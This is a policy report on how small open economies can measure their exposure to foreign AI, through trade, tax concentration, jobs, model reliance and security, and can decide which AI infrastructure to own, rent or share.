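# How small open economies can shape and weather the transition to advanced AI

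## What makes a small open economy different

A small open economy trades heavily with the rest of the world but is too small to move world prices or interest rates. Economists call such a country a price taker. If Danes drank twice as much coffee, the world price of coffee would hardly change, and if the Danish government borrowed twice as much, world interest rates would stay about the same. A recession in Denmark mostly lowers sales and incomes within Denmark, whereas a recession in the United States also lowers them in dozens of other countries.

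Economists usually measure openness by the trade ratio, which is exports plus imports divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. In World Bank figures for the early 2020s, the ratio was roughly 300 percent in Singapore, somewhat over 200 percent in Ireland, about 150 percent in Estonia and around 50 percent in New Zealand, compared with about 25 percent in the United States. The ratio can exceed 100 percent because exports count at their full price, including imported parts, while GDP counts only the value added within the country.

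Officials and scholars use different population limits to define small states. The World Bank's Small States Forum sets its limit at 1.5 million people, though it includes Jamaica, with 2.9 million, while the Forum of Small States at the United Nations, which Singapore founded in 1992, has 108 members with populations of up to roughly 10 million (Long, 2022, *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*). Most academic definitions stop at 10 or 15 million, and a few go as high as 30 million (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2017, *Small State Foreign Policy*). Any limit is arbitrary, but the UN forum's suits the subject of AI best because it includes rich, diversified trading economies such as Singapore, Ireland and New Zealand, which a limit of 1.5 million would exclude. In this report, a small state has fewer than about 10 million people. Sweden and the Netherlands, which are small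 open economies with larger populations, are used as comparisons.

### Who makes AI, and how it reaches a user

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company trains one by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until the results are good. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Training happens before a model's release, while a bank or ministry that relies on AI needs inference every working day. Both training and inference need compute, meaning specialised chips and the power to run them.

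Most frontier models run in remote data centres, often abroad, which receive users' requests and send back only the answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot take the copy back. An export control is a law that requires a company to get a government licence before supplying a technology to foreigners. Governments have long applied export controls to goods like advanced chips, and these laws can also cover access to a model.

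A producer state is a state whose companies build frontier models, which in practice means the United States or China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2025 that the United States held about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued, and China about 15 percent. The catalogue covered only a minority of the world's machines, so the combined 90 percent indicates only roughly how concentrated computing power is. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the same two countries lead in model development, private investment, research output and patents. Switzerland and Finland host two of the world's most powerful supercomputers, Alps and LUMI, but neither country has a company at the frontier. Good public machines help researchers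 but do not supply the money, staff and repeated training runs that a frontier developer needs.

### Why small countries prosper, and why their incomes swing

A country of five million already depends on foreigners for aircraft, medicines and most of its software, so depending on them for another important technology would not be unusual. There is a good deal of theory on why such dependence can leave the country better off.

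*The Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2003) treats the size of a country as a trade-off. A larger population spreads the fixed cost of an army, a court system or a tax office over more taxpayers and gives firms a larger home market, but it also contains more people who disagree about what the government should do. A manufacturer in a country of five million may never reach an efficient scale if it can sell only at home, but open trade lets it sell to the world. Openness therefore removes much of the economic penalty for being small. *Small States, Great Power?* (Long, 2017) draws out a political corollary of this argument, that small countries have an interest in pressing for more open trade as their number grows. Small states remain vulnerable, however, because their prosperity depends on access to markets whose rules larger states mostly write.

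Easterly and Kraay (2000) found in *Small States, Small Problems?* that, after allowing for location, small states had higher incomes per head than other states, largely because they were more productive, and grew no more slowly. Their growth rates varied more from year to year, however, partly because changes in world prices affect open economies more. The study covered countries of under about a million people, so its findings apply to Ireland or Singapore only by analogy. Still, the typical small-state problem is a bad year caused by events abroad, so a policy designed to cure slow growth would be misdirected.

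The size of that bad year follows from simple arithmetic. A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. When they change, the gain or loss of income is roughly

change in income (as a share of GDP) ≈ ½ × trade ratio × change in the terms of trade.

When exports and imports balance, the export share of GDP is half the trade ratio. If export prices fall 4 percent relative to import prices, a country with a trade ratio of 150 percent loses about 3 percent of GDP in purchasing power, while one with a ratio of 25 percent loses half a percent.

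### Paying for openness at home

Many small countries have built institutions to share this risk, and most have not tried to reduce it by trading less. In *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, Rodrik (1998) found that government spending is higher in countries more exposed to trade, among both rich and poor countries and after a wide range of controls. He argues that a larger public sector insures against repeated outside shocks, because public jobs and spending do not shrink when a foreign market does, which steadies incomes.

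If the insurance reading is right, external risk should matter more than trade itself. Rodrik tested this in an earlier working-paper version of the same study by combining openness with direct measures of risk, namely uncertainty in the terms of trade and the concentration of exports in a few products. The combined terms were statistically significant, while openness alone lost its significance or even turned negative. A country that trades heavily in many goods with steady prices has no special need for a large state. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019), a working paper from the CESifo research network in Munich, links openness to bigger government where export prices are volatile and the country is also a democracy, so that voters can turn a wish for security into spending.

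*Openness, Country Size and the Government* (Alesina and Wacziarg, 1997) offers a rival account, showing that smaller countries have larger public sectors relative to GDP and are also more open. On this view, some of Rodrik's correlation comes from size: a small country trades more, and it also pays for a parliament, a foreign ministry and a statistics office out of a smaller economy. The two accounts can both be partly true, but a finance minister should care about the mix, because spending of Rodrik's kind protects households when exports fall and the overhead of running a small state does not. A government that counts this overhead as protection will overestimate how well insured it is.

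Insurance through the budget is only part of what small countries have done. In *Small States in World Markets* (1985), the political scientist Peter Katzenstein studied seven of them: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. They depended too much on trade to protect their industries, and they lacked the resources to remake those industries by state direction. Instead, they kept markets open, compensated the people who lost by it, and adjusted quickly. Katzenstein called the politics behind this democratic corporatism, a system in which national federations of employers and unions bargain with the government, informally and across many issues at once. A union that accepts a plant closure this year can ask for retraining money or a wage deal in return, and it expects to be in next year's negotiations to make sure it gets what it was promised.

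These bargains grew out of a shared sense of vulnerability as well as openness. In *Small States and Small States Revisited* (2003), Katzenstein complained that reviewers of his earlier book had missed its most important cause, the perception of vulnerability. Several of these countries had seen bitter domestic conflict between the wars. Depression, war and occupation, or the threat of it, persuaded their employers and unions that they shared a predicament, and they developed a habit of partnership. That partnership relied on unions and nationalised industry in Austria and on banks and exporters in Switzerland.

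It is harder to say how well this worked. Katzenstein cites 48 performance indicators gathered by the political scientist Jonas Pontusson, of which 42 favoured the small European states over the large ones. But many of these measure social spending and equality, which not everyone will count as success, and the large states did better on income per head and on growth from 1960 to 1990. Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, in a well-known text on research design, objected that the book could not isolate what caused the small states' results. Katzenstein partly agreed, saying that adding countries such as Ireland, Finland or New Zealand would have strengthened the inferences. Those countries are among the most relevant here, and the original seven include none of the small states of East Asia. Iceland, also outside the sample, is a warning. It opened up its finance without a comparably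 broad bargain between business, labour and the state, and its banks collapsed in 2008.

### Influence and shelter

Compensation deals with shocks after they happen. International relations scholars long doubted that small states could do anything about the shocks themselves. Robert Keohane's review essay *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) classed states by their effect on the international system, from great powers, which determine its shape, to "system ineffectual" states, which can only adapt to it. But "if Lilliputians can tie up Gulliver", the essay argued, scholars should study them as carefully as the giant.

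*It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship* (Long 2017) proposes dropping the category of small state and studying unequal relationships one by one, because a country may be weak against a neighbour militarily but much less so in trade. *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (Long 2022) turns this into questions a foreign ministry can ask before it approaches a great power: how far the request departs from the great power's existing policy, how much its officials care about the issue, and whether they agree among themselves. An export licence for a country of five million is a small matter in Washington, so it is easy to grant but also easy to neglect.

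Long sorts small states' means of influence by source. A small state may have an asset of its own, such as its location or a scarce commodity, or it may persuade a larger state to act on its behalf or combine with other small states. Thorhallsson and Steinsson stress that small states cannot staff every negotiation, so they get results by choosing a few issues and putting their best people on them. They also warn that small states have varied interests and seldom form natural coalitions, except over questions of size itself.

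Where small states lack influence, they look for shelter, which is protection that a larger state or an organisation provides in return for some of their freedom of action. Baldur Thorhallsson, an Icelandic political scientist, developed the idea with Alyson Bailes and Bradley Thayer. Shelter can be political, such as an alliance or the cover of international rules, or economic, such as a loan or entry to a common market. It can also be societal, meaning the flow of people and ideas that keeps a small society from stagnating. Iceland is the standard case. During the Second World War and the Cold War, its position in the North Atlantic mattered first to Britain and then to the United States, and both gave it generous economic and diplomatic benefits in return for its acquiescence. The benefits lasted as long as the position was valuable, which is the main argument against relying on this kind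 of shelter.

Early in the Cold War, Thorhallsson and Steinsson report, the United States refused Iceland access to American intelligence because it judged the country unable to store the material safely. A small state that asks for controlled chips or a copy of an advanced model could face the same objection. Keeping them safe requires inspectors, secure buildings and security-cleared engineers, and a small administration may have few of each.

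### What changes when the import is AI

Much of this applies directly to AI. A small state is a price taker for AI services, as it is for oil. If cheap AI pushes down the world price of the translation, software or back-office work that it exports, its terms of trade fall, and the formula above gives a first estimate of the loss. Alesina and Spolaore's reasoning also applies, and it favours depending on foreign models. Training a frontier model has a very large fixed cost, which developers recover from customers around the world, so a small country that rents the model doesn't have to pay for the training alone. This is an ordinary gain from trade, and a government that gives it up for the sake of independence should know how much it is losing.

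AI creates a new kind of import dependence because inference, unlike oil, cannot be stockpiled. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, which gives them time to find another seller when one cuts them off. When a model runs in a foreign data centre, the provider or its government can end access immediately, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026. A year earlier, a developer in Southeast Asia quoted by RSIS had asked: "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?"

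Small states already depend on foreign operators for cloud storage, card payments and satellite navigation, and those operators could stop the services. AI differs in its reach, since one model may write a bank's software, answer a tax office's letters and draft a hospital's records, so a single decision abroad can affect all of them at once. Replacing a model also takes work. Another may be available within hours, but each organisation must test it on its own tasks and rebuild whatever it had fitted to the old one. Running an open-weight model on domestic machines is the closest a country can come to stockpiling AI as it would oil, provided it has the machines and the model is good enough for the job.

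Bargaining power also differs. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with Middle Eastern oil in the twentieth century and notes where the comparison fails. Foreign oil companies came for a resource that the host country could eventually take back, whereas AI companies come to sell. A host government in a dispute with them may be able to withhold electricity, land or data, but it has no resource comparable to oil. Many of these companies now market sovereign AI, which is national control over some part of AI, and Yew and colleagues fear that the sellers will end up defining what control means. A buyer can guard against this by asking whether an offer covers the data, the chips, the model or the rules for their use. A domestic data centre that runs a foreign model under a foreign licence may give the country control over the data, but not much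 over the rest.

A government in this position has a natural order of work. It first measures how far exports, jobs, taxes and public services depend on foreign AI, because until then it cannot tell which protections are worthwhile. It then decides what to own outright or share with neighbours, and how to keep access to the models it will go on renting. Both decisions depend on scarce compute, so it next bargains for chips and data centres and chooses partners. Many small states will prefer to hedge by keeping useful relations with rival powers, or by holding assets that do well in different futures, so that no single outcome is ruinous. They can also offer partners something in return if their law can create a regulatory niche, a line of business that a jurisdiction attracts through its rules, testing services or legal status. At home, exporters and workers will need the help that Katzenstein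 described, and the budget must be able to pay for it in a bad year. Ireland's fiscal watchdog uses the term "excess corporation tax" for company tax receipts beyond what the domestic economy explains, and such receipts can fall as quickly as they rose. International rules come last because a small state's bargaining power over them depends on the expertise, partners and credibility it has gained from the earlier work.

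## Measuring how exposed a country is

An exposure account is a short annual table showing where a change in AI would affect a country's income, budget and public services. A finance ministry can compile most of it from records the state already holds. The five entries are kept separate because adding a share of jobs to a share of tax revenue would be meaningless.

| Entry | Indicator | Data source |
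|---|---|---|
| Services exports that AI can do | Domestic value added in those exports, as a share of national income | Trade statistics and input–output tables |
| Concentration of the tax base | Concentration index for company tax, and company tax as a share of all revenue | The tax authority's own returns |
| Reliance on foreign models | Share of essential services that would fail if one foreign state's models became unavailable | Survey of ministries, banks, hospitals and utilities, checked by drills |
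| Jobs | Share of workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work and adds little to the worker | Labour force survey matched to an occupational exposure index |
| Security | Share of essential operators that install an urgent software fix within two days | The national cybersecurity agency's scans and incident reports |

### Exports and taxes

Statisticians can define AI-exposed exports broadly or narrowly. Services that can be delivered over computer networks made up 56 percent of world services exports in 2025, according to *Digital economy and technology*, a statistics page from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body. That category includes teaching, medical advice and charges for intellectual property, so it gives an upper limit on the AI-exposed share. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at Harvard and the OECD, an organisation of mostly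 rich economies, counts only the five sectors whose work AI affects most: finance, IT, professional and technical services, publishing and broadcasting, and telecommunications. These sectors supplied about three quarters of Luxembourg's exports and about 40 percent of exports from each of Ireland, Israel and the United Kingdom in 2019, the latest year for which the study had the necessary trade tables.

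Gross exports overstate what a country stands to lose. Ireland exported $525 billion of services in 2024, according to the OECD, or about €485 billion at that year's exchange rate. Its modified gross national income, which leaves out the global operations that multinationals book in Ireland, was only €321 billion, according to the International Monetary Fund's yearly review, *Ireland 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Much of the export revenue pays for imported inputs or goes to foreign owners. Foreign-controlled companies made 79 percent of Ireland's services exports in 2023, while domestically controlled ones made 70 percent of Denmark's, according to Eurostat figures in EU Reporter. A measure of exposure should therefore count only the value added at home, which the OECD's input–output tables give by sector, and compare it with national income wherever multinationals inflate GDP.

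A large exports entry doesn't necessarily mean a loss. The same five sectors supply about 40 percent of Ireland's imports, so cheaper services would reduce what it pays for imports as well as what it earns from exports. A country with a small entry can still lose. Filippucci and colleagues find that commodity exporters such as Norway and Australia would lose much of their competitiveness if they alone failed to adopt AI, because buyers switch easily between suppliers of oil or ore.

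For the tax entry, the usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities apply to market shares. The analyst squares each payer's share of the total and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is close to 0 when thousands of companies each pay a little, and 1 when one company pays everything. Its inverse, 1/H, gives the number of equal-sized payers that would produce the same concentration.

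Irish corporation tax supplies realistic shares. Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, a note from Ireland's fiscal watchdog, estimates that two technology groups paid almost 40 percent of the 2024 total, the top three payers 46 percent and the top ten almost 60 percent. Suppose that the two technology groups paid 20 percent each, the third group 6 percent and the next seven 2 percent each, and that thousands of companies shared the rest. Then

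H ≈ 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.06² + (7 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.086

and 1/H is about 12, so this tax base is no more diversified than one with a dozen equal payers. Even that is generous, because both technology groups could lose profits in the same AI downturn. Treating them as one payer raises H to 0.166 and cuts the number of equal payers to 6. It is worth calculating the index both ways, since the gap between the two results shows how much of the apparent diversification would vanish in an AI shock. Cronin had to estimate who the largest payers were because company returns are confidential. A tax authority has the exact figures and could publish the index without naming anyone.

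### Models, jobs and security

Reliance on foreign models is the hardest kind of exposure to measure. The IMF lists reliance on external providers among the risks to Ireland's financial system but does not quantify it. Filippucci and colleagues want governments to harmonise their surveys of AI use because the existing ones are hard to compare. Harmonised surveys would still need extra questions on whose model a firm uses, where it runs and what staff would do without it.

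Banks are the easiest place to start, because the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms since January 2025 to keep a register of their contracts with outside technology suppliers. A government could ask the same of hospitals, utilities and its own ministries. Suppose a country lists 40 essential services, 18 of them use American models, and 12 of those 18 could not meet their deadlines without them. The indicator is then 12 out of 40, or 30 percent. The survey has to identify the underlying model, since a domestic software company may be reselling a foreign one. Respondents will also overestimate how well they could cope without the model until they test it by switching the model off for an afternoon and timing the recovery.

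Estimates for the jobs entry can differ greatly depending on whether they count exposed jobs or lost ones. *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland* (Hrynczuk, 2026) reports a finding by Ireland's Department of Finance that 63 percent of Irish employment is relatively exposed to AI. In the main scenario of *AI & income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the department and a Dublin research institute, only 7 percent of workers lose their jobs, a figure taken from an earlier study and described as an upper bound. Exposure means that AI can do some of a job's tasks, which may make the worker redundant or more productive. Doorley and colleagues therefore use an index that also scores complementarity, meaning how far AI is likely to help the worker. The jobs entry should count occupations with high exposure and low complementarity.

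Governments without good occupational data can use an existing index. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares what AI can do in nine cognitive, social and physical domains with what each occupation requires, and finds that AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a language model to classify 18,797 work tasks in the context of each of 124 countries. Poor countries can start with these classifications, but need to check them with local employers. Poorer small states may also see AI's losses before its benefits. A study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, reported by Dawn, finds that workers in automatable jobs in developing countries are often already online, while many of those whom AI could help lack a reliable connection.

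The security entry should measure how quickly defenders act. AI can help an attacker turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to install the fix. A cybersecurity agency can scan operators' internet-facing systems and record how many still run the vulnerable version after two days. It can compare this with the incident reports that the EU's NIS2 directive requires, which begin with a warning due within 24 hours. Scans miss systems that are offline, so the agency will also need to inspect power plants and water works.

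One company can appear in several entries, since a multinational may account for a large part of a country's exports, company tax and skilled jobs. The IMF warns that a shock to Ireland's multinationals would reduce income tax and value-added tax receipts as well as company tax. The account should therefore list, confidentially if necessary, every company that is large in two or more entries.

### The example economy

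An invented country, the example economy, shows what these ratios mean in money. It has 5 million people and a GDP of $250 billion, or $50,000 per person. Unlike Ireland's, its GDP is close to its national income. It exports $50 billion of AI-exposed services a year. Sixty percent of that is domestic value added, so the exports entry is $30 billion, or 12 percent of GDP.

The government collects $75 billion a year in tax, including $15 billion of corporate tax, and has a savings fund of $50 billion. The fund equals a little over three years of corporate tax but eight months of all tax revenue. If the country's corporate tax were as concentrated as Ireland's, its three largest payers would pay $6.9 billion, about 9 percent of all tax revenue. Peak electricity demand is 5 gigawatts, so a single data centre drawing 500 megawatts would raise it by a tenth.

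### Three scenarios, and how fast they could arrive

**AI succeeds and spreads.** In this scenario models keep improving, access stays open and companies around the world adopt them. Filippucci and colleagues estimate the effect on each sector over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed × rise in the share of firms using AI

The calculation uses a gain of 30 percent per task, based on experiments with AI assistants. If AI can speed up half of a sector's tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, the sector's productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6 percent. A model of world trade then uses these gains to estimate how prices and incomes change.

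Forecasts of AI's total economic effect differ widely. Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that AI will add from under 0.1 to about 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. In their own central case, it adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per head, depending on the country. For the example economy, that range would mean about $2.5 billion to $25 billion a year in extra income after a decade. The central case has AI spreading as fast as computers and the internet did. The average gain is about 40 percent smaller if AI spreads at the pace of electricity, and about 50 percent larger if it spreads like mobile phones. In World Trade Organization simulations republished by WITA, a trade association in Washington, AI raises world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, with the largest growth in services delivered online.

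These forecasts could easily be too slow. The study's baseline measure of exposed tasks uses what language models could do in 2023, and its gain per task comes from people working with an assistant, which is a poor guide to systems that finish whole projects alone. Filippucci and colleagues acknowledge that other economists expect much faster, accelerating growth if AI matches people at all cognitive tasks. A small exporting country should therefore plan for the mobile-phone pace or faster. It should also watch the prices its service companies can charge for new contracts, which will change before the annual trade statistics do.

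A country's productivity gains from AI depend heavily on domestic adoption. If every country adopted AI as fully as the United States, labour productivity in the countries that gain least would rise by about 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with 0.1 at their own adoption rates.

**AI investment collapses.** In this scenario, investors decide that AI companies will not earn enough to justify what they have spent. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, around 8 percent of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported. The Bank said that borrowing on this scale made the financial system more vulnerable. Other forecasters were less worried. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026*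 (2026) judged risks to be more balanced than in April, though it still listed a market correction among them. Cronin noted in February that analysts expected the two technology groups to keep growing at least through the year.

Nobody can say when such a collapse would happen, but the order of events is fairly predictable. Share prices fall within days, companies cancel orders and freeze hiring over the following months, and corporate tax receipts drop as lower profits reach tax returns. ESRI, the Dublin institute that worked with the Department of Finance on the jobs study, thinks AI poses a larger risk to Ireland than to other economies outside the United States because of Ireland's technology jobs and corporate tax, the Irish Examiner reported. Borrowing costs for data-centre companies are probably a better early sign than share prices, since lenders gain little from a boom and worry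 more about default.

AI investment could collapse even if the technology succeeds. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warned that stronger competition could reduce the profits investors expect, and therefore investment, even if the productivity gains arrive. A small state could then have cheap, excellent models and a budget shortfall at the same time.

**Access is cut off.** In this scenario, a foreign government or provider withdraws its best models from the country while competitors elsewhere keep them. This can happen in a day, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June 2026. No forecast gives a credible probability for it, so a government has to base its preparations on how much damage a cutoff would do. Possible warnings include new licence rules in a producer state, a dispute over sanctions or a provider's refusal to guarantee advance notice of a cutoff in its contract.

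Filippucci and colleagues come closest to measuring that damage. They ran their model once for each country, assuming that the country adopted no AI while every other country did. The country still gains from cheaper imports, but its exporters lose customers to more productive rivals, and for most countries the two effects nearly cancel out. In the median OECD country, income growth is only 0.03 percentage points a year higher. A country that would have gained 0.8 points a year by adopting AI ends the decade about 7 percent poorer than it would have been, which in the example economy is about $20 billion a year. A sudden cut-off would probably hurt more at first, because companies would already have reorganised their work around AI and in some cases dismissed the people who used to do that work.

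### The IMF's model of Ireland

A government can use a computable general equilibrium model to test how these scenarios would affect its whole economy. The model is a set of equations for how firms, households and traders respond to prices, and a computer finds the prices that balance supply and demand in every market at once. The economist then changes an input such as productivity, solves the equations again and compares the two results. Khabbazan (2026) applied this method to Ireland in *Ireland Selected Issues*, an IMF paper completed in June. The model divides the world into eight regions, including Ireland, and each region's economy into 44 sectors. It is static, so it compares a 2025 baseline with a later equilibrium without modelling the years in between. The AI scenarios raise productivity in every region by low, medium or high amounts, with larger gains in some countries and sectors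 than in others.

| Change from the 2025 baseline, percent | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 2.5 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| Exports | 2.7 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Capital income | 2.7 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| Labour income | 1.4 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Household consumption | 7.3 | 20.0 | 29.4 |

Capital income rises twice as fast as labour income in the high case. The resulting shift is moderate. If each had started with half of national income, labour's share would fall to just under 49 percent. The consumption figures are more doubtful. Consumption rises almost three times as fast as GDP, but in a model where all profits earned in Ireland go to a single Irish household. In reality, foreign shareholders receive much of that money, so Irish families could not spend it.

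Khabbazan acknowledges that the model leaves out unemployment, the transition between the two equilibria and the electricity that AI uses in data centres. Even without that electricity, Ireland's carbon emissions rise by about 17 percent in the high case, simply because the economy is larger, so the true pressure on the power system would be greater than the model shows. These omissions are reasonable in a study of long-run gains, but they make the model a poor test of the bad scenarios.

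The model's main limitation is its assumption that labour and capital move freely between sectors. When AI reduces the need for workers in pharmaceuticals, where employment falls by 7 percent in the high case, the model moves them into chemicals, transport or hotels without any unemployment, and no buildings or machines stand idle. An investment collapse does its harm during the adjustment period that the model leaves out. It also hits particular companies, and the model represents sectors rather than individual taxpayers, so it cannot show what happens when one of the three largest taxpayers has a bad year.

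Because every region gains, the results also don't cover the access scenario, in which Ireland loses its models while others keep theirs. In the high case, Irish export prices fall by 1.6 percent and import prices by 2.3 percent, so Ireland's terms of trade improve slightly. In the access scenario, foreign rivals would push down the prices of Irish services while Irish costs stayed the same. Khabbazan could run that case by setting Ireland's productivity gain to zero, much as Filippucci and colleagues did for each country in their model. But Khabbazan's model also keeps employment constant, so it would still leave out the layoffs.

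A better test would begin with workers who need time to find new jobs. Doorley and colleagues offer one way to model the effects on households. They select workers to lose their jobs according to how exposed their occupations are, raise the pay of those who remain by 2.6 percent, increase returns on capital by 0.4 percentage points and recalculate every household's taxes and benefits. The tax and welfare system halves the losses of higher-income households, and the government budget bears the other half. But the study leaves out foreign trade, so it can't show how a fall in export demand would affect employment.

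ESRI's economy-wide scenarios fill part of that gap. ESRI (2025) estimated that cutting employment in pharmaceuticals and information and communication by 10 percent would lower modified national income by 1.5 percent by 2030, and that a 5 percent fall in export demand would lower it by 3.2 percent. The fall in export demand would also raise the unemployment rate by 3.5 percentage points (The Irish Times, *Sudden drop in exports would have severe impact on economy, ESRI warns*, 2025). If the example economy responded in the same proportions, the job cuts would cost it $3.75 billion a year and the fall in exports $8 billion. ESRI did not design either shock to represent AI, but both are close to what an investment collapse would do to a country that hosts foreign technology companies.

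A ministry can apply the same scenario to a trade model, a household tax and benefit model and the tax authority's list of its largest payers, passing results from one to the next quarter by quarter, rather than wait for one model that does everything. The trade model should allow one country to lose access to AI after its companies have come to depend on it, assign profits to their actual owners, and limit new data centres to the electricity available. The ministry should also model an investment collapse and a loss of access together, because a savings fund invested in world shares would lose value in the same months that the tax receipts it is meant to replace fell.

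## Deciding what to build, buy or share

Once a government knows where it depends on foreign AI, it has to decide which parts to own, which to rent and which to share with its neighbours. Those parts are electricity, chips, data centres, models, data, applications, and people who can test whether the systems work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates what a state with little AI capability of its own could afford. The table uses the paper's costs and adds rows for power and applications. All the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

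| Layer | What a small state can own | Indicative cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Power stations, grid connections and the rules for allocating them | About 5 megawatts for a national research machine | Shortages, and a weak bargaining position |
| Chips and data centres | Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to foreign models |
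| Models | An open-weight model adapted to national languages and needs | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Neglect of local needs by global developers |
| Data | National records and text, with legal power to audit the systems that use them | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Applications | Software and working methods that can switch between models | Ordinary IT budgets | Falling behind through slow adoption |
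| Testing | Staff who can judge, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Reliance on unsuitable systems |

Training a frontier model costs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that individual training programmes in 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Developers publish few of their costs, so these figures could be well off. Hardware costs are easier to estimate. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The spending also has to be repeated, because the hardware and energy cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

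In the example economy, the affordable layers would cost $97.5 million a year, or 0.13 percent of tax revenue. This assumes the government spends $150 million on machines, spread over their four-year life, plus $20 million a year on running them, $10 million a year on two adapted models and $30 million a year on testing. A single 100,000-chip cluster would cost 4 to 7 percent of one year's tax revenue before any training began.

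The $150 million would buy about 3,000 chips at $50,000 each, the top of the range that the cluster price implies. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run its very large open-weight model, Kimi K3, so the government could run up to 46 copies. Whether that is enough depends on how many officials, hospitals and utilities would need the model at the same time.

On the earlier estimate, a decade without AI would cost the example economy about $20 billion a year. If the chance of losing access is 5 percent in any year, and domestic machines would prevent a tenth of the loss, the expected saving is roughly $100 million a year (0.05 × 0.10 × $20 billion), about what the programme costs. Both percentages are assumptions, and a short interruption would cost less than a decade without AI. A government that thinks a cut-off is less likely, or its own machines less useful,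 should buy less.

### Which layers to own first

Testing should come first, because a government must be able to judge existing models to know whether it needs to build its own. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, told an AI safety conference that public institutions need enough technical understanding to assess for themselves whether the risks they take are acceptable (Teo 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). Singapore is also launching a scheme to accredit private testers, which will spread the work beyond the civil service.

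Applications are a close second. Woodward and Rogoyski report the Tony Blair Institute's view that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI already available. A hospital or tax office benefits from a model through the software around it. If that software can switch models, the organisation keeps most of its investment when a model becomes unavailable.

Electricity supply is the layer that small states most often own already, and it can give them something to bargain with. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will look for leverage in scarce resources such as critical minerals and cheap energy. Chips are the layer small states own least often. Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch company ASML are essential to the whole chip industry, but both countries have more than 10 million people and spent decades building those firms. Chatham House's *How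 middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends this kind of specialisation as one of four approaches. A country without such a firm has to import its chips, which lose value quickly as faster ones arrive, so buying some every year is safer than making one large purchase.

Two researchers at the consulting firm Accenture offer a rule for dividing a budget among the layers. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, advise a government to spend on each until the last dollar brings the same benefit everywhere. In their model, spending x on a layer gives it a capacity of 1 − e^(−ax), where a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. Capacity runs from 0 to 1, and the first dollars add the most. Control over models also depends on data (D) and compute (C) together:

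model control = 1 − e^(−ax) + θ × D × C, up to a maximum of 1

Here θ is the strength of the link between data and compute. Because the formula multiplies the two capacities, a lopsided budget wastes money. A country with 0.8 in compute and 0.1 in data has a product of 0.08, while one with 0.45 in each has about 0.20. This is why a supercomputer does little for a country that has not organised its data. The planner chooses the weight on each layer, so the rule doesn't determine how much independence a government should want.

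### Where the dependence moves

Most governments have put infrastructure first anyway. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, published its Sovereign AI Index in April 2026 to track AI projects that governments back with public money. The first edition covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* in Consensus Drift, a newsletter by one of the index's compilers. An update with data to June raised the count to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Infrastructure made up 59 percent of the projects and data only 9 percent, although a state's own court records, patient files and parliamentary transcripts are among the few AI inputs that no foreign company can supply.

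The April edition of the index found that about 70 percent of projects had at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involved an American company. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that the share with a disclosed foreign partner had fallen to 63 percent by June, because about half of the projects added since January named none. The index probably understates foreign dependence, since a project that names no foreign partner may still run on imported chips. Nvidia alone supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

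CNAS concludes that a country which builds a national data centre to escape American cloud companies becomes dependent on American chip suppliers instead. Building one can still be worthwhile, because a cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, whereas chips already installed keep working after an export ban. The country then has a few years to find replacements before its chips wear out or fall too far behind.

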